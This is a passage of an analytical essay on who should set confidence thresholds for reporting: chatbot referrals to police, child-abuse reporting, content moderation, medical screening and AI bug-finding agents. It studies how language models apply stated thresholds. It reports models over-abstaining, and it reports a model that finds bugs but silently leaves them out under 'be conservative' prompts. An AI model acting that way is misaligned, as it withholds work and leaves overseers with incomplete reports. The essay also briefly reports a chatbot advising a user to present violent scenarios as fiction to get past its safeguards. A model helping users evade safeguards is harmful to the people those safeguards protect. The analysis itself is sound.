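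Precision might be higher than in this example because real threats also include domestic violence and stalking, which are much more common than mass shootings. It could also be lower if many people write violent fiction or describe violent thoughts they would never act on. But violence presented as fiction isn't always harmless. The Canadian Press said Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards.

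Privacy is another objection, and it applies even when the police never act. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns of self-censorship and of police reviewing private conversations. It suggests that the bill's "crisis intervention services" could include the police. However, the clause that would require a chatbot to direct the user to such a service doesn't require the company to pass on the conversation. The worry about self-censorship is harder to dismiss, because people who expect a chatbot to report their violent thoughts may stop mentioning them, and the company may then lose the chance to point those people towards help.

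A case in Brazil shows how seriously a single report can affect the person reported. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer whom authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, he spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved the boy's life, or it may have put an innocent man in custody.

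The missing replies would matter in either case, because a message that looks like a plan may look different when an investigator can see the question it answered. A fuller report would reveal more private information, but it could also help the police clear an innocent person sooner.

How confident a platform must be depends on how it will respond. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reviewers could refer threats against other people to the police, but that the company did not automatically refer people at risk of self-harm, in order to protect their privacy. Showing someone a crisis line by mistake does little harm, so a chatbot can do it on weak evidence. Banning an account takes stronger evidence, and calling the police takes more still.

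Milder responses, such as bans, don't always replace more serious ones. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, but she used another that OpenAI didn't connect to her. A ban can therefore make a dangerous person harder to monitor without making anyone safer.

### More than 200 referrals, but out of how many?

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, which it said were helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo points out that OpenAI didn't say how many referrals it made in earlier quarters, how many users or conversations were involved, or how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without those figures, we can't tell whether OpenAI is reporting too many people or too few.

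OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes three decisions that come before a referral to the police. Software flags a conversation or account. Trained staff then read it in context and dismiss it, ban the user or escalate it. A smaller group of cases gets a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A real threat can be missed at any of these stages, so lowering the threshold for notifying the police won't help with a conversation that nobody escalates.

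Reviewers may also see a conversation too late. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI doesn't state in its policy how many flagged chats its staff can read or how quickly. If reviewers are already behind, making the software more sensitive will only lengthen the queue.

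OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has promised data on how well its safeguards work, but it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country. To judge the threshold, outsiders would need to know, at a minimum, how many cases reached each stage and what the police concluded about the people OpenAI reported.

Under its published policy on government requests for user data, Google may give information to the authorities if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, a test similar to OpenAI's. The policy covers Google's services in general, so it gives little detail about how the company treats a worrying conversation with its chatbot, Gemini. Neither company states its test as a probability, so two reviewers at the same company could agree that an attack was 5% likely and still disagree about whether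 that made it "credible".

United States law gives companies a lot of discretion in emergencies. The Stored Communications Act allows, but doesn't require, a provider to disclose messages without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury makes disclosure necessary.

Lawsuits may lower the confidence a company requires before it reports a user. OpenAI faces dozens of claims over a report it didn't make, while someone it reports wrongly may never find out, and so never sue. Like a radiologist who worries about being sued for a missed cancer, a company in this position has a reason to report more often than the public might want.

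### Alerts to parents

A parent can often check an alert much more easily than the police can, by talking to their child, which is a reason to alert parents at a lower threshold. But a false or careless alert can damage a teenager's trust, and it could be dangerous if the parent is abusive. A teenager who expects an alert may also stop telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their teenager's. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. It shares only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. Since July 2026 it has also alerted linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). It is working on another alert for when it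 pauses a teenager's account over repeated discussion of violence.

These alerts don't always work. Chakarian, in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report of such failures in October 2026. Such a failure may mean that the threshold is too high, but the software may also have missed the danger, a reviewer may have dismissed it, or the alert may have come too late. A useful test would separate these causes and include harmless conversations, because otherwise a system could pass by alerting parents to everything.

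In its description of its parental controls, OpenAI mentions settings that families can customise, but not one for the sensitivity of distress alerts. The parent of a child who has previously attempted suicide might want to hear about any sign of distress, while another parent might want to hear only about an emergency. Such a setting would be easy to add, but making it fair would be hard because it would also affect the teenager's privacy. Human reviewers would have to read more conversations for families who chose a sensitive setting.

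In April, OpenAI announced a similar feature that would let adults choose a "trusted contact" to be notified when the user may need support. This avoids part of the problem, since the person whose privacy is at stake chooses who is notified.

### Why platforms over-report child sexual abuse material

Companies report child sexual abuse material far more often than they report threats. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the American reporting system, between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. It averaged about 63,000 reports a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals it made in the following quarter. The material may be more common than credible threats, but the laws covering the two are also very different.

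American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline and passes reports to the police. Services don't have to search for the material. Since 2024, a large platform that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to \$850,000 for a first offence. The law also largely protects companies from lawsuits over their reports.

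A platform has a strong reason to report anything doubtful, as does a bug hunter who loses nothing by a false report. Investigators and the people reported bear most of the burden of false reports, so a threshold that makes sense for the platform can be much too low for everyone else.

Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory described the results in a 2024 study of the CyberTipline, based on interviews with people at platforms, NCMEC and law enforcement agencies. Police had more reports than they could investigate and struggled to tell which ones might lead them to a child in danger. Many reports lacked basic information about the suspect or the content, and some concerned widely shared memes. Two reports could look equally important even though only one involved someone abusing a child.

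The study also described a legal obstacle that delays the checking of some reports. If nobody at the platform has looked at a file, NCMEC and the police may need a warrant to open it. A platform that reports automatic matches without having a person view them therefore saves its own staff time but creates more work for investigators. Some platforms also failed to record that someone had viewed a file, which can cause the same delay.

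The problem has since taken a new form. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had scanned data for training its AI models. NCMEC said it could do little with Amazon's reports because they didn't show where the material came from. Amazon said it preferred over-reporting to missing cases. But a report that doesn't help anyone find a victim or an offender prevents very little harm, even when the material is real.

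OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes changes to laws, companies' practices and AI safeguards so investigators can act on reports faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and support for investigators. The tool could increase the number of reports, so investigators will need that support.

False reports can also do lasting harm. The New York Times reported in 2022 on a father who had photographed his toddler's groin because a doctor needed to see an infection. Google flagged the photographs and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore his account even after receiving evidence that the report was a false positive.

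Bill C-34 would handle uncertain material in two steps. If a social media company has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that content sexually victimises a child, it would have to block access within 24 hours. It would then hear from the person who posted the content and keep it blocked only if there were "reasonable grounds to believe" this, which is a stricter test in Canadian law. The lower bar for the first step makes sense because blocking a harmless picture for a few days does much less damage than leaving a real abuse image online, and the company can reverse a mistaken block in a way that it can't reverse a police report.

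### Meta's decision to remove less

Platforms also set confidence thresholds for removing posts. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would require much higher confidence from its software before taking a post down. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, explained the decision in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. Meta had been removing millions of posts a day and estimated that 10% to 20% of these removals might be mistakes, which would put their precision at about 80% to 90%.

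The change mainly affected less serious violations, such as insults, for which Meta would usually wait for a user to report a post before acting. It would keep searching automatically for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged that, as a trade-off, the company would "catch less bad stuff".

Meta reported the first results in May 2025. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, mistaken enforcement in the United States fell by about half. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 6 or 7 of every 10,000 views on Facebook to about 9. Bullying and harassment, which also started at 6 or 7, rose to 7 or 8. Meta attributed the increase in bullying to a spike in such posts in March, and the increase in violent content partly to its effort to reduce mistakes.

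These figures suggest that the higher threshold spared many harmless posts and let through somewhat more harmful ones. They don't show whether the change was worthwhile. Meta counts a wrongly removed holiday photograph and a wrongly removed warning about police violence as one mistake each. An average across all views also doesn't show whether a few people received most of the additional abuse. Meta decided what counted as a mistake and measured the results itself, so the figures are hard for anyone else to check.

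When a harmful post mostly affects the person reading it, the platform doesn't have to choose one threshold for everyone. In 2019, Google's Jigsaw unit released Tune, an experimental browser extension that scored comments for toxicity. Readers could turn a dial to hide anything that looked even mildly abusive, or to leave everything visible.

Jigsaw warned that Tune would hide some harmless comments and miss some abusive ones. It also said that Tune wasn't meant for direct targets of harassment, who might need to see threats to stay safe. A filter like this doesn't protect someone whose attacker posts her home address where other people can read it, so a platform still needs a common threshold for that kind of harm.

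### Who learns about the mistakes

OpenAI decides when to call the police, but the people it reports and the officers who respond bear much of the burden of its false positives. A user whom OpenAI bans can appeal, which gives the company a chance to discover a mistake, but a person it reports to the police may not know there is anything to appeal. Under Bill C-34, a social media company telling a user how it handled flagged content could not mention any report it had made to the police. Secrecy can protect an investigation, but it also prevents an innocent person from correcting the record.

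The police can more easily discover a false report, because they can interview the person and search for weapons. But finding no evidence of a plan doesn't prove there was no danger, and a visit may itself have changed the person's mind. If the police told OpenAI what they found, OpenAI could still learn which kinds of conversation rarely lead to a real threat, and raise its reporting threshold only for those.

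Failures to report a real threat usually come to light only after someone has been hurt. OpenAI connected an account it had banned to a killer because the shooting was in the news and the police named her. If another user commits an assault that gets less publicity, the company may never learn that it had flagged the attacker months earlier.

British Columbia's government says that OpenAI has refused to share Van Rootselaar's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without the chats, the province can't judge whether the reviewers made a reasonable mistake or ignored an obvious threat.

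## Deciding who sets the threshold and asking them for it

In security and medicine, as in content moderation, the people who set the threshold often don't bear the consequences of its errors:

| | Security | Medicine | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a false positive | Developers and maintainers who check it | The patient, and whoever funds the extra tests | The person reported, and the police |
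| Who pays for a miss | The software's users and its owner | The patient | The victims |
| Who sets the threshold | Usually the sender, sometimes together with the recipient | Screening programmes, hospitals, professional bodies and individual doctors | The platform, within the law |
| Who learns of false positives | Maintainers, when they check | Doctors, after more tests | The police, who may not tell the platform |
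| Who learns of misses | Often nobody, until someone else finds or exploits the bug | Programmes that follow patients up, sometimes years later | Often nobody, unless a crime gets attention |

In all three fields, people discover false positives sooner than misses, so someone who both reads the reports and sets the threshold will see more reasons to raise it than to lower it. Fear of being sued for a miss, however, pushes them to lower it.

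Wikipedia volunteers use a service called ORES to score how likely each edit is to be damaging, and other editors later undo many of the bad ones. *ORES-Inspect* (2024) describes a tool that helps find both kinds of error by searching 35.6 million edits from 2019 for cases where the score doesn't match what editors did. Edits that ORES rated damaging but nobody undid within a year are likely to include false positives, and edits that it rated harmless but someone undid are likely to include misses. A software project could similarly compare the findings an agent held back with the bugs that people reported later.

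### Why the recipient should usually choose

The recipient knows most of what goes into the threshold: what a real finding is worth to them, how long a report takes to check, and how many hours they have. The sender has to guess these things, and they change. A team that loses an engineer or is about to release a product may want a different threshold next week.

People may also pay more attention to warnings if they have chosen the threshold themselves. *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019) compared an adjustable alarm with one fixed at a low threshold in a simulated computer security task. People with the adjustable alarm trusted it more, responded to more of its warnings and performed better. But they tended to choose high thresholds, so some of the benefit may have come from fewer false alarms rather than from having a choice. People who took more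 financial risks also chose higher thresholds, which suggests the settings partly reflected personality.

A recipient can set the threshold without picking a probability. *ORES* (2019) describes a service from which a program can request the threshold that flags the fewest edits while still catching at least 75% of the damaging ones. In one example, the service returns 0.32. The program can repeat the request if the model changes. Wikipedia also offers its editors yellow, orange and red flags with different balances of precision and recall. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) reports that the flags' thresholds have changed partly in response to editors' feedback.

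### When a miss harms someone else

A recipient who considers only their own losses may set the threshold too high. The bank in the opening example wanted reports of any bug more than 4% likely to be real, because it would lose the equivalent of 50 hours' work to a real one. If its customers would lose another 450 hours to the same bug, counting everyone's losses lowers the threshold to about 0.4%.

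False positives can also harm people who have no say in the threshold. Soon after ORES launched, its developers received complaints that it was biased against anonymous editors. An editor looking for vandalism might be happy to check a few extra flags, but if she removes a newcomer's good edit by mistake, the newcomer may stop editing.

This is a reason to limit the recipient's choice, but usually not to take it away. A regulator may know what a leak would do to the bank's customers, but the bank knows how many reports its engineers can read. If the regulator demands more reports than that, some will go unread. The regulator could instead set the highest threshold the bank may use for bugs that expose customers' money, and let the bank choose any threshold below that.

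Medicine has informal limits on how high a threshold can reasonably be. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, consider it unreasonable for any patient or doctor to demand more than a 20% risk of high-grade prostate cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. Within that limit, they expect preferences to vary. A man with young children may want a biopsy at a low risk, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may not.

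### When the recipient would rather not know

Some recipients ask for fewer reports because a true report would be unwelcome. A company that learns of a flaw may have to delay a release or tell its customers. An overseer who receives reports about an AI's own work has a similar conflict of interest if a report of serious misbehaviour would stop the company from selling that AI.

Not wanting to know can be reasonable. Patients can decline to hear about genetic risks unrelated to their illness, and they bear most of the consequences, although their relatives may share the variant. But a company that declines to hear about a flaw in its product leaves its customers with a risk they haven't accepted.

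One way to tell a busy recipient from one who wants to stay ignorant is to offer to have someone else check the reports and pass on only the confirmed ones. A volunteer with too little time should welcome the offer, while a manager who refuses it is probably worried about what the reports will contain.

The agent should report a few kinds of severe finding whatever the recipient prefers. A fixed rule to report them makes sense when missing one could cause serious, irreversible harm to other people and someone can act on the report in time. If the usual recipient has a reason to ignore such reports, the agent should also send them to someone else, such as a security chief outside the product team.

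An instruction to always report still needs a threshold, because an agent can give almost anything a small chance of being dangerous. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 items the agent examines each week are in code that handles network traffic, and 10 of those contain real bugs. With the detector from the earlier examples and a threshold of 1%, the agent would report about 9 of the 10 bugs along with 71 false positives. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would add less than one real bug a week and 177 false positives. A rule that punishes only misses also encourages senders to report everything, as the law on child sexual abuse material has done.

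### How badly people set thresholds

Another objection to letting recipients choose the threshold is that people are bad at it. The most detailed evidence comes from two experiments by Botzer and colleagues, published in 2010.

In one experiment, 72 engineering students played quality inspectors. A light turned red if a product seemed faulty and green if it seemed intact, and the students decided whether to make the product or discard it. They also set how suspicious a product had to look before the light turned red, and could change this after every ten products. The chance of a fault was 15% or 85%. The students lost 120 points for one kind of error and 50 for the other, and they knew which was which.

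A third of the students saw how each setting would affect the light's *predictive values*, which are the chance that a product is faulty when the light is red and the chance that it is intact when the light is green. Another third saw the light's *diagnostic values*, such as the share of faulty products that would turn it red, and the rest saw neither.

The settings were wrong on average in every group. The table expresses them as $\beta$, the ratio from the section on costs. Here, the light turns red when a faulty product is at least $\beta$ times as likely as an intact one to produce the reading.

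| Chance of a fault | Costlier error | Best $\beta$ | Chosen with predictive values | Chosen with diagnostic values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 2.4 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 15% | False alarm | 13.6 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 85% | Miss | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 85% | False alarm | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.96 |

Students who saw predictive values adjusted well when faults became more or less common, but they almost ignored the costs of errors. When faults were rare and false alarms became the costlier error, they should have demanded nearly six times as much evidence, but they demanded only about a fifth more. Students who saw diagnostic values adjusted in the right direction for both fault frequency and costs, but not far enough.

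Seeing predictive values still helped overall. Students who saw them lost an average of 8.67 points per product, compared with 9.87 for students who saw diagnostic values and 11.75 for those who saw neither. Only the difference between the students who saw predictive values and those who saw neither was statistically significant.

The other experiment, with 57 students, separated the effect of the costs from that of the fault rate. It started with a 30% chance of a fault and costly false alarms, for which the best $\beta$ was 5.6. Botzer and colleagues then changed either the chance of a fault or the costs, and designed each change to lower the best $\beta$ to 0.42. Students who saw predictive values started with a $\beta$ of 3.7. They lowered it too far, to 0.2, when faults became more common, but only to 1.5 when misses became costlier. Both kinds of information clearly helped this time,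 with average losses of 7.48 points with predictive values, 9.5 with diagnostic values and 12.76 with neither.

Many students said they had looked for a setting that was about 95% reliable for one kind of event and 85% for the other. A recipient might ask for "95% accuracy" out of the same habit, regardless of how much harm false reports and missed findings would do. In the bug-hunting example, a recipient who insisted that 95% of reports be real would hear about only 23 of 100 bugs.

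Botzer and colleagues conclude that designers should calculate thresholds and set them automatically where possible. They also warn that predictive values may not help when real problems are very rare, since people who insist on high precision would catch almost none of them. Bugs, cancers and violent threats are much rarer than the faults in these experiments.

In an earlier experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, which Botzer and colleagues summarise, people moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time but still performed nearly as well as those whose threshold the computer adjusted for them.

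One possible explanation is that small errors in a threshold do little harm. In the bug-hunting example, the volunteer would gain 115 hours a week at her best threshold, 40%, compared with 111 at 30% and 114 at 50%. At 10% she would gain nothing, because the time spent on false reports would cancel out the value of the real ones. So a recipient's answer only has to be roughly right, though a badly wrong one can make the agent useless.

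In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) point out that the right threshold is hard to work out, especially because people react strongly to false positives, and that the information needed to work it out is hard to collect.

Even trying out the settings may not help people choose. Gadala and colleagues had 47 people correct spelling mistakes in four passages, using a simulated spell-checker that flagged more words in two of the passages than in the other two. Afterwards, 35 of them had a preference, but they were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting with which they had made fewer errors. With so few people, the test could have missed a modest tendency to choose well. Better spellers were no better at choosing, nor were people for whom the setting made a bigger difference.

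The best setting also depended on the person and the text. On easy passages, stronger editors made 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while weaker editors did better with the other one. On difficult passages, weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, while the choice of setting made almost no difference to stronger editors. Gadala and colleagues suggest that suppliers test their tools on realistic users and tasks, and use the results to advise people on settings.

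None of these studies involved an AI agent that searches for problems and reports them, but they are good evidence against giving recipients a slider and expecting them to work out where to set it. They are weaker evidence against letting recipients decide at all, because someone who can't calculate a threshold may still know how long a report takes to check and which bugs would cause her serious trouble. Software can calculate the threshold from that information.

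### Which arrangement suits which case

| Who sets the threshold | When this works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient alone | They bear most of the harm from both errors | They may choose badly or never hear about misses |
| The recipient, within limits | Misses can harm others, but the recipient knows their own costs and capacity | The limits may demand more work than they can do |
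| The sender | There are many recipients, mistakes are cheap to fix, and recipients can override the default | The sender may have its own reasons to report too much or too little |
| An outside body | The people harmed have no say, the recipient may not want to know, or everyone needs the same standard | It may be slow to adapt and know little about local costs |

For most agents that report bugs, it is probably best to let the recipient choose the threshold within limits. A company that runs a payment system needs those limits, but a developer working alone on a prototype hardly does, because a missed bug will mostly hurt her.

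A sender's default is useful for people who don't want to choose, but the sender has to guess what will help them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an AI tool that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The researchers used a low threshold of 0.11 because they assumed specialists would work better with a tool that missed less. When eight specialists used its suggestions to check their own work, they found more real awakenings but also added false ones. Measured against an expert consensus, they were no more accurate on average than without the AI, though they moved closer to the labels the AI had learned from. Gadala and colleagues note that adjustable thresholds also have a drawback, because they allow organisations to shift responsibility for some failures to users. A supplier that offers settings should therefore explain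 what each one does.

An outside body can study harms that individuals tend to overlook. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 people in Britain to choose among imaginary screening programmes or opt for no screening. About two-thirds focused on preventing deaths and would probably take part even in a programme that had only harms. About a quarter weighed benefits against harms. Dennison and colleagues stress that public health bodies are responsible for assessing the evidence before introducing or changing a programme. If such a body followed what most people said they wanted, it might approve a programme that did no good.

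### Asking a recipient for their tolerance

Suppose the recipient is a software company's security team, which has 100 hours a week to check reports, and each report takes an hour to check. As before, the agent examines 10,000 items a week, of which 100 contain real bugs.

The best starting point is the unit the team already uses. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who wouldn't do more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which means a threshold of 10%. Similarly, the security team might be willing to open three reports to find one real bug.

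That answer could mean two things. If the team means that one in three reports should be real on average, the threshold is about 7%, and the team will get 234 reports a week. If it wants even the weakest report to have a one-in-three chance of being real, the threshold is 33%, and it will get 81. A good follow-up question is, "After you've read the best reports, would you open three more to find one more bug?" If the team says yes, it wants the 33% threshold.

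The team should then see what several settings would do. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* presents a model for deciding on prostate biopsies in this way, by comparing it with an existing rule. At a threshold of 25%, the model avoided 44 biopsies without missing any more significant cancers than the rule did. At 30% it avoided 65 but missed six more. A patient can judge those numbers more easily than the percentages alone. For the security team, the weekly numbers would be:

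| Threshold | Real bugs reported | False reports | Real bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74 | 111 | 26 |
| 20% | 64 | 52 | 36 |
| 30% | 57 | 30 | 43 |
| 40% | 51 | 19 | 49 |
| 60% | 40 | 7 | 60 |

The team can compare two rows at a time, with the thresholds hidden. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) proposed this method because people often state their preferences inaccurately when asked directly. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues tried it with ten people in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022). Each person repeatedly chose between two imaginary cancer tests with different numbers of hits and errors. After each round of answers, the software halved the range in which the person's threshold could lie.

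The resulting thresholds ranged from 3% to 36%. For nine of the ten people, the threshold correctly predicted more than 85% of their choices in 15 further comparisons. All ten knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. The study was small and didn't compare this method with any other, but it suggests that people can make these choices even when they can't put a number on how much worse one error is than the other.

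Suppose the security team prefers the 40% row to the 20% row. It is giving up 13 extra bugs to avoid 33 extra false reports, so it wants more than about 28% of extra reports (13 in 46) to be real. If it then prefers the 30% row to the 40% row, it is accepting 11 extra false reports to get 6 extra bugs, so about 35% (6 in 17) is good enough. Its threshold is therefore between about 28% and 35%, which fits its original answer of one in three.

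Next, the team should judge about twenty past findings without seeing the agent's confidence or knowing which were real. This tests whether the team's answers hold up when it looks at actual code, and someone can time each check. If the team wants to see a finding with 15% confidence in the code that handles network traffic, but not one with 60% confidence in a test script, it needs more than one threshold.

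To convert the answers into thresholds, suppose checking a report takes an hour, a false report does another hour's worth of harm, and catching an ordinary bug saves five hours. The cost rule then gives a threshold of 2/6, or 33%, which matches the team's choices. If catching a network bug saves 20 hours, its threshold is 2/21, or about 10%. If the rule's results had not matched the team's choices, the team would have needed to find out why before relying on either.

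Some recipients can't express harm in hours. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* suggests asking doctors to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to give a necessary treatment and how much they would regret giving an unnecessary one. A doctor who answered 70 and 10 would have a threshold of 10/(10 + 70), or 12.5%.

Finally, the team should confirm the result in counts of reports and bugs. If a tenth of the code and a tenth of the bugs involve network traffic, the agent will produce about 91 reports a week under the two thresholds, 34 of them false, and will miss 43 real bugs. Handling those reports fits within the team's 100 hours. If a regulator required the agent to report network bugs at 1% confidence, those reports alone would take about 80 hours, so the team would need more staff or a much higher threshold for everything else.

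Some people change their minds when they learn about the possible harms. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on bowel cancer screening in which 47 people at first accepted any number of false positives they were offered to find one more cancer. After the researchers explained the possible harms, 16 of them set a limit.

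How a question is asked also affects the answer, as the breast cancer surveys suggested. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* found that people would accept 205 more false positives to save one life, which falls between the typical French and American answers in those surveys. If a recipient gives very different answers to two versions of the same question, someone should show them the conflict and ask again rather than treat the average as their tolerance.

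### When two recipients disagree

Boone and colleagues also asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between a standard scan and one that would find one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened but produce more false positives. The typical patient would accept 4,250 extra false positives to find that cancer, and the typical professional would accept 1,250. Since 4,250 was the highest number offered, many patients might have accepted more.

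A false positive in this study meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, and the researchers had told people that about one in 500 colonoscopies perforates the bowel. At that rate, 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for one extra cancer found, and 1,250 would cause two or three. The patients may have had good reasons to fear cancer more than the professionals did, but some may not have made this calculation. Both sides should see what their answers imply before anyone settles such a disagreement.

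If the disagreement remains and the recipients can receive separate reports, each should have their own threshold. A compromise can be worse for both. The table shows what the agent would be worth each week to the bank and the volunteer from the opening example:

| Arrangement | Value to the bank | Value to the volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds of 4% and 40% | 3,598 hours | 115 hours |
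| Both at 22%, halfway between | 2,995 hours | 97 hours |
| Both at 7% | 3,510 hours | −78 hours |

If the bank and the volunteer had to share one list, adding their costs together would give a threshold of about 7%, the shared threshold with the highest combined value. But nearly all the benefit would go to the bank, and the volunteer would lose 78 hours a week. She would be right to refuse unless the bank compensated her.

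The bank could do better by checking every finding above 4% and sending the volunteer only the confirmed bugs. She would hear about 84 real bugs instead of 51 and have no false reports to check. The bank should also send fixes, because otherwise she would have more bugs than she could deal with.

Separate thresholds don't work when the recipients share a single decision, such as whether to remove an edit from Wikipedia. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) suggests adapting the procedures Wikipedia uses for other disputes, such as asking for a third opinion or inviting comments from the whole community. A company could let its developers and security team argue their cases to a manager who is responsible for both wasted time and missed bugs. A person reported to the police can't take part in the discussion beforehand, so an outside body should set the limits and check a sample of the decisions.

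## Getting an existing model to follow a stated threshold

A security team can apply its chosen threshold, such as 33%, in two ways. The simpler is *self-filtering*, in which the agent's instructions state the threshold and the agent holds back any finding below it. The alternative is *separate filtering*, in which the agent records every finding with a confidence and a severity, and another step decides which findings each recipient gets.

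Neither self-filtering nor separate filtering requires retraining the model. Self-filtering works only if the model withholds findings that fall below the stated threshold. With separate filtering, an ordinary program can compare each finding's confidence with the threshold, but the model still has to supply a useful confidence estimate.

### Does a model follow the number it is given?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested self-filtering on questions rather than findings. They gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. Each model had to privately estimate how likely its answer was to be right. If the estimate was above a stated percentage, it gave the answer. Otherwise, it chose a fifth option that passed the question to an all-knowing "oracle". The researchers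 varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

They also needed to know how confident each model was before it saw any threshold. To measure this, they asked the same questions without the fifth option, took the probability the model gave its chosen answer, and corrected that probability using 1,000 other questions.

GPT-4o withheld more answers as the threshold rose, and the answers it did give were more often right. But it was far more cautious than its instructions. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a rule to its choices, which implies that at a stated threshold of $T$ percent, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about

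$$c = \frac{T + 97.6}{1.8}$$

If it had followed the instructions exactly, $c$ would have equalled $T$. Instead, the rule gives these values:

| Threshold in the instructions | Confidence at which GPT-4o answered half the time |
|---|---|
| 20% | 65% |
| 40% | 76% |
| 60% | 88% |
| 80% | 99% |

If a bug-hunting agent behaved like this, the volunteer who asked for a threshold of 40% would get about 76%, and the bank that asked for 4% would get about 56%. Lowering the number in the prompt wouldn't fully solve the problem, because even a stated threshold of zero produces an actual threshold of 54%. The cut-off was also gradual. Under the fitted rule, at a stated threshold of 40%, GPT-4o withholds about a quarter of the answers in which it was 95% confident.

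Models can apply the same stated threshold differently. In the fitted rules, a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise in the threshold of 1.8 points for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. The figure would be 1 for a model that followed the threshold exactly, so only DeepSeek was close.

The prompt's wording also mattered. The prompt that worked on GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one that made it abstain on every question. A developer who tried only the first prompt might have concluded that Gemma couldn't follow a threshold.

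A model also has an implicit threshold when the prompt doesn't state one. In another part of the study, the prompt included the advice "better to be safe than sorry" and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its implicit threshold was about 77%.

That caution eliminated 337 right answers along with 229 wrong ones. GPT-4o had answered 637 of the 1,000 questions correctly when it couldn't abstain, but gave only 300 right answers and 134 wrong ones when it could. A separate filter might have done much better. GPT-4o's corrected confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, and under the bell-curve model from the first section, the 434 answers with the highest confidence would have been about 94% correct, compared with the 69% GPT-4o achieved by choosing when to answer. This is a rough estimate, partly because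 GPT-4o's preferred answer changed on 18% of the questions once it could abstain.

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the other models are also well behind the current frontier, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to how an agent built today would perform. In the test described in the first section, the newer GPT-5 became more reluctant to give an answer that the prompt described as risky, but it wasn't asked to apply a numerical threshold.

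### When a model takes "be conservative" literally

Newer models may follow a stated threshold more closely and so report fewer of the bugs they find. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns developers about code-review prompts with phrases such as "only report high-severity issues", "be conservative" or "don't nitpick". Given such a prompt, Opus 4.8 may investigate the code as thoroughly as earlier models did, find the bugs, and then leave out those it considers below the threshold. Precision typically rises, but recall can fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs.

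A team that counted only reported bugs could easily misread this and might replace the model with a worse one, when it only needed to change a sentence in the prompt.

In its guide, Anthropic recommends telling the model to report every issue, including uncertain and minor ones, with a confidence level and an estimated severity, so that a later step can rank them. If a developer wants the model to filter its own findings in one pass, Anthropic advises replacing words like "important" with a concrete rule. In its example, the model is told to report any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and to leave out only issues that are purely about style or naming.

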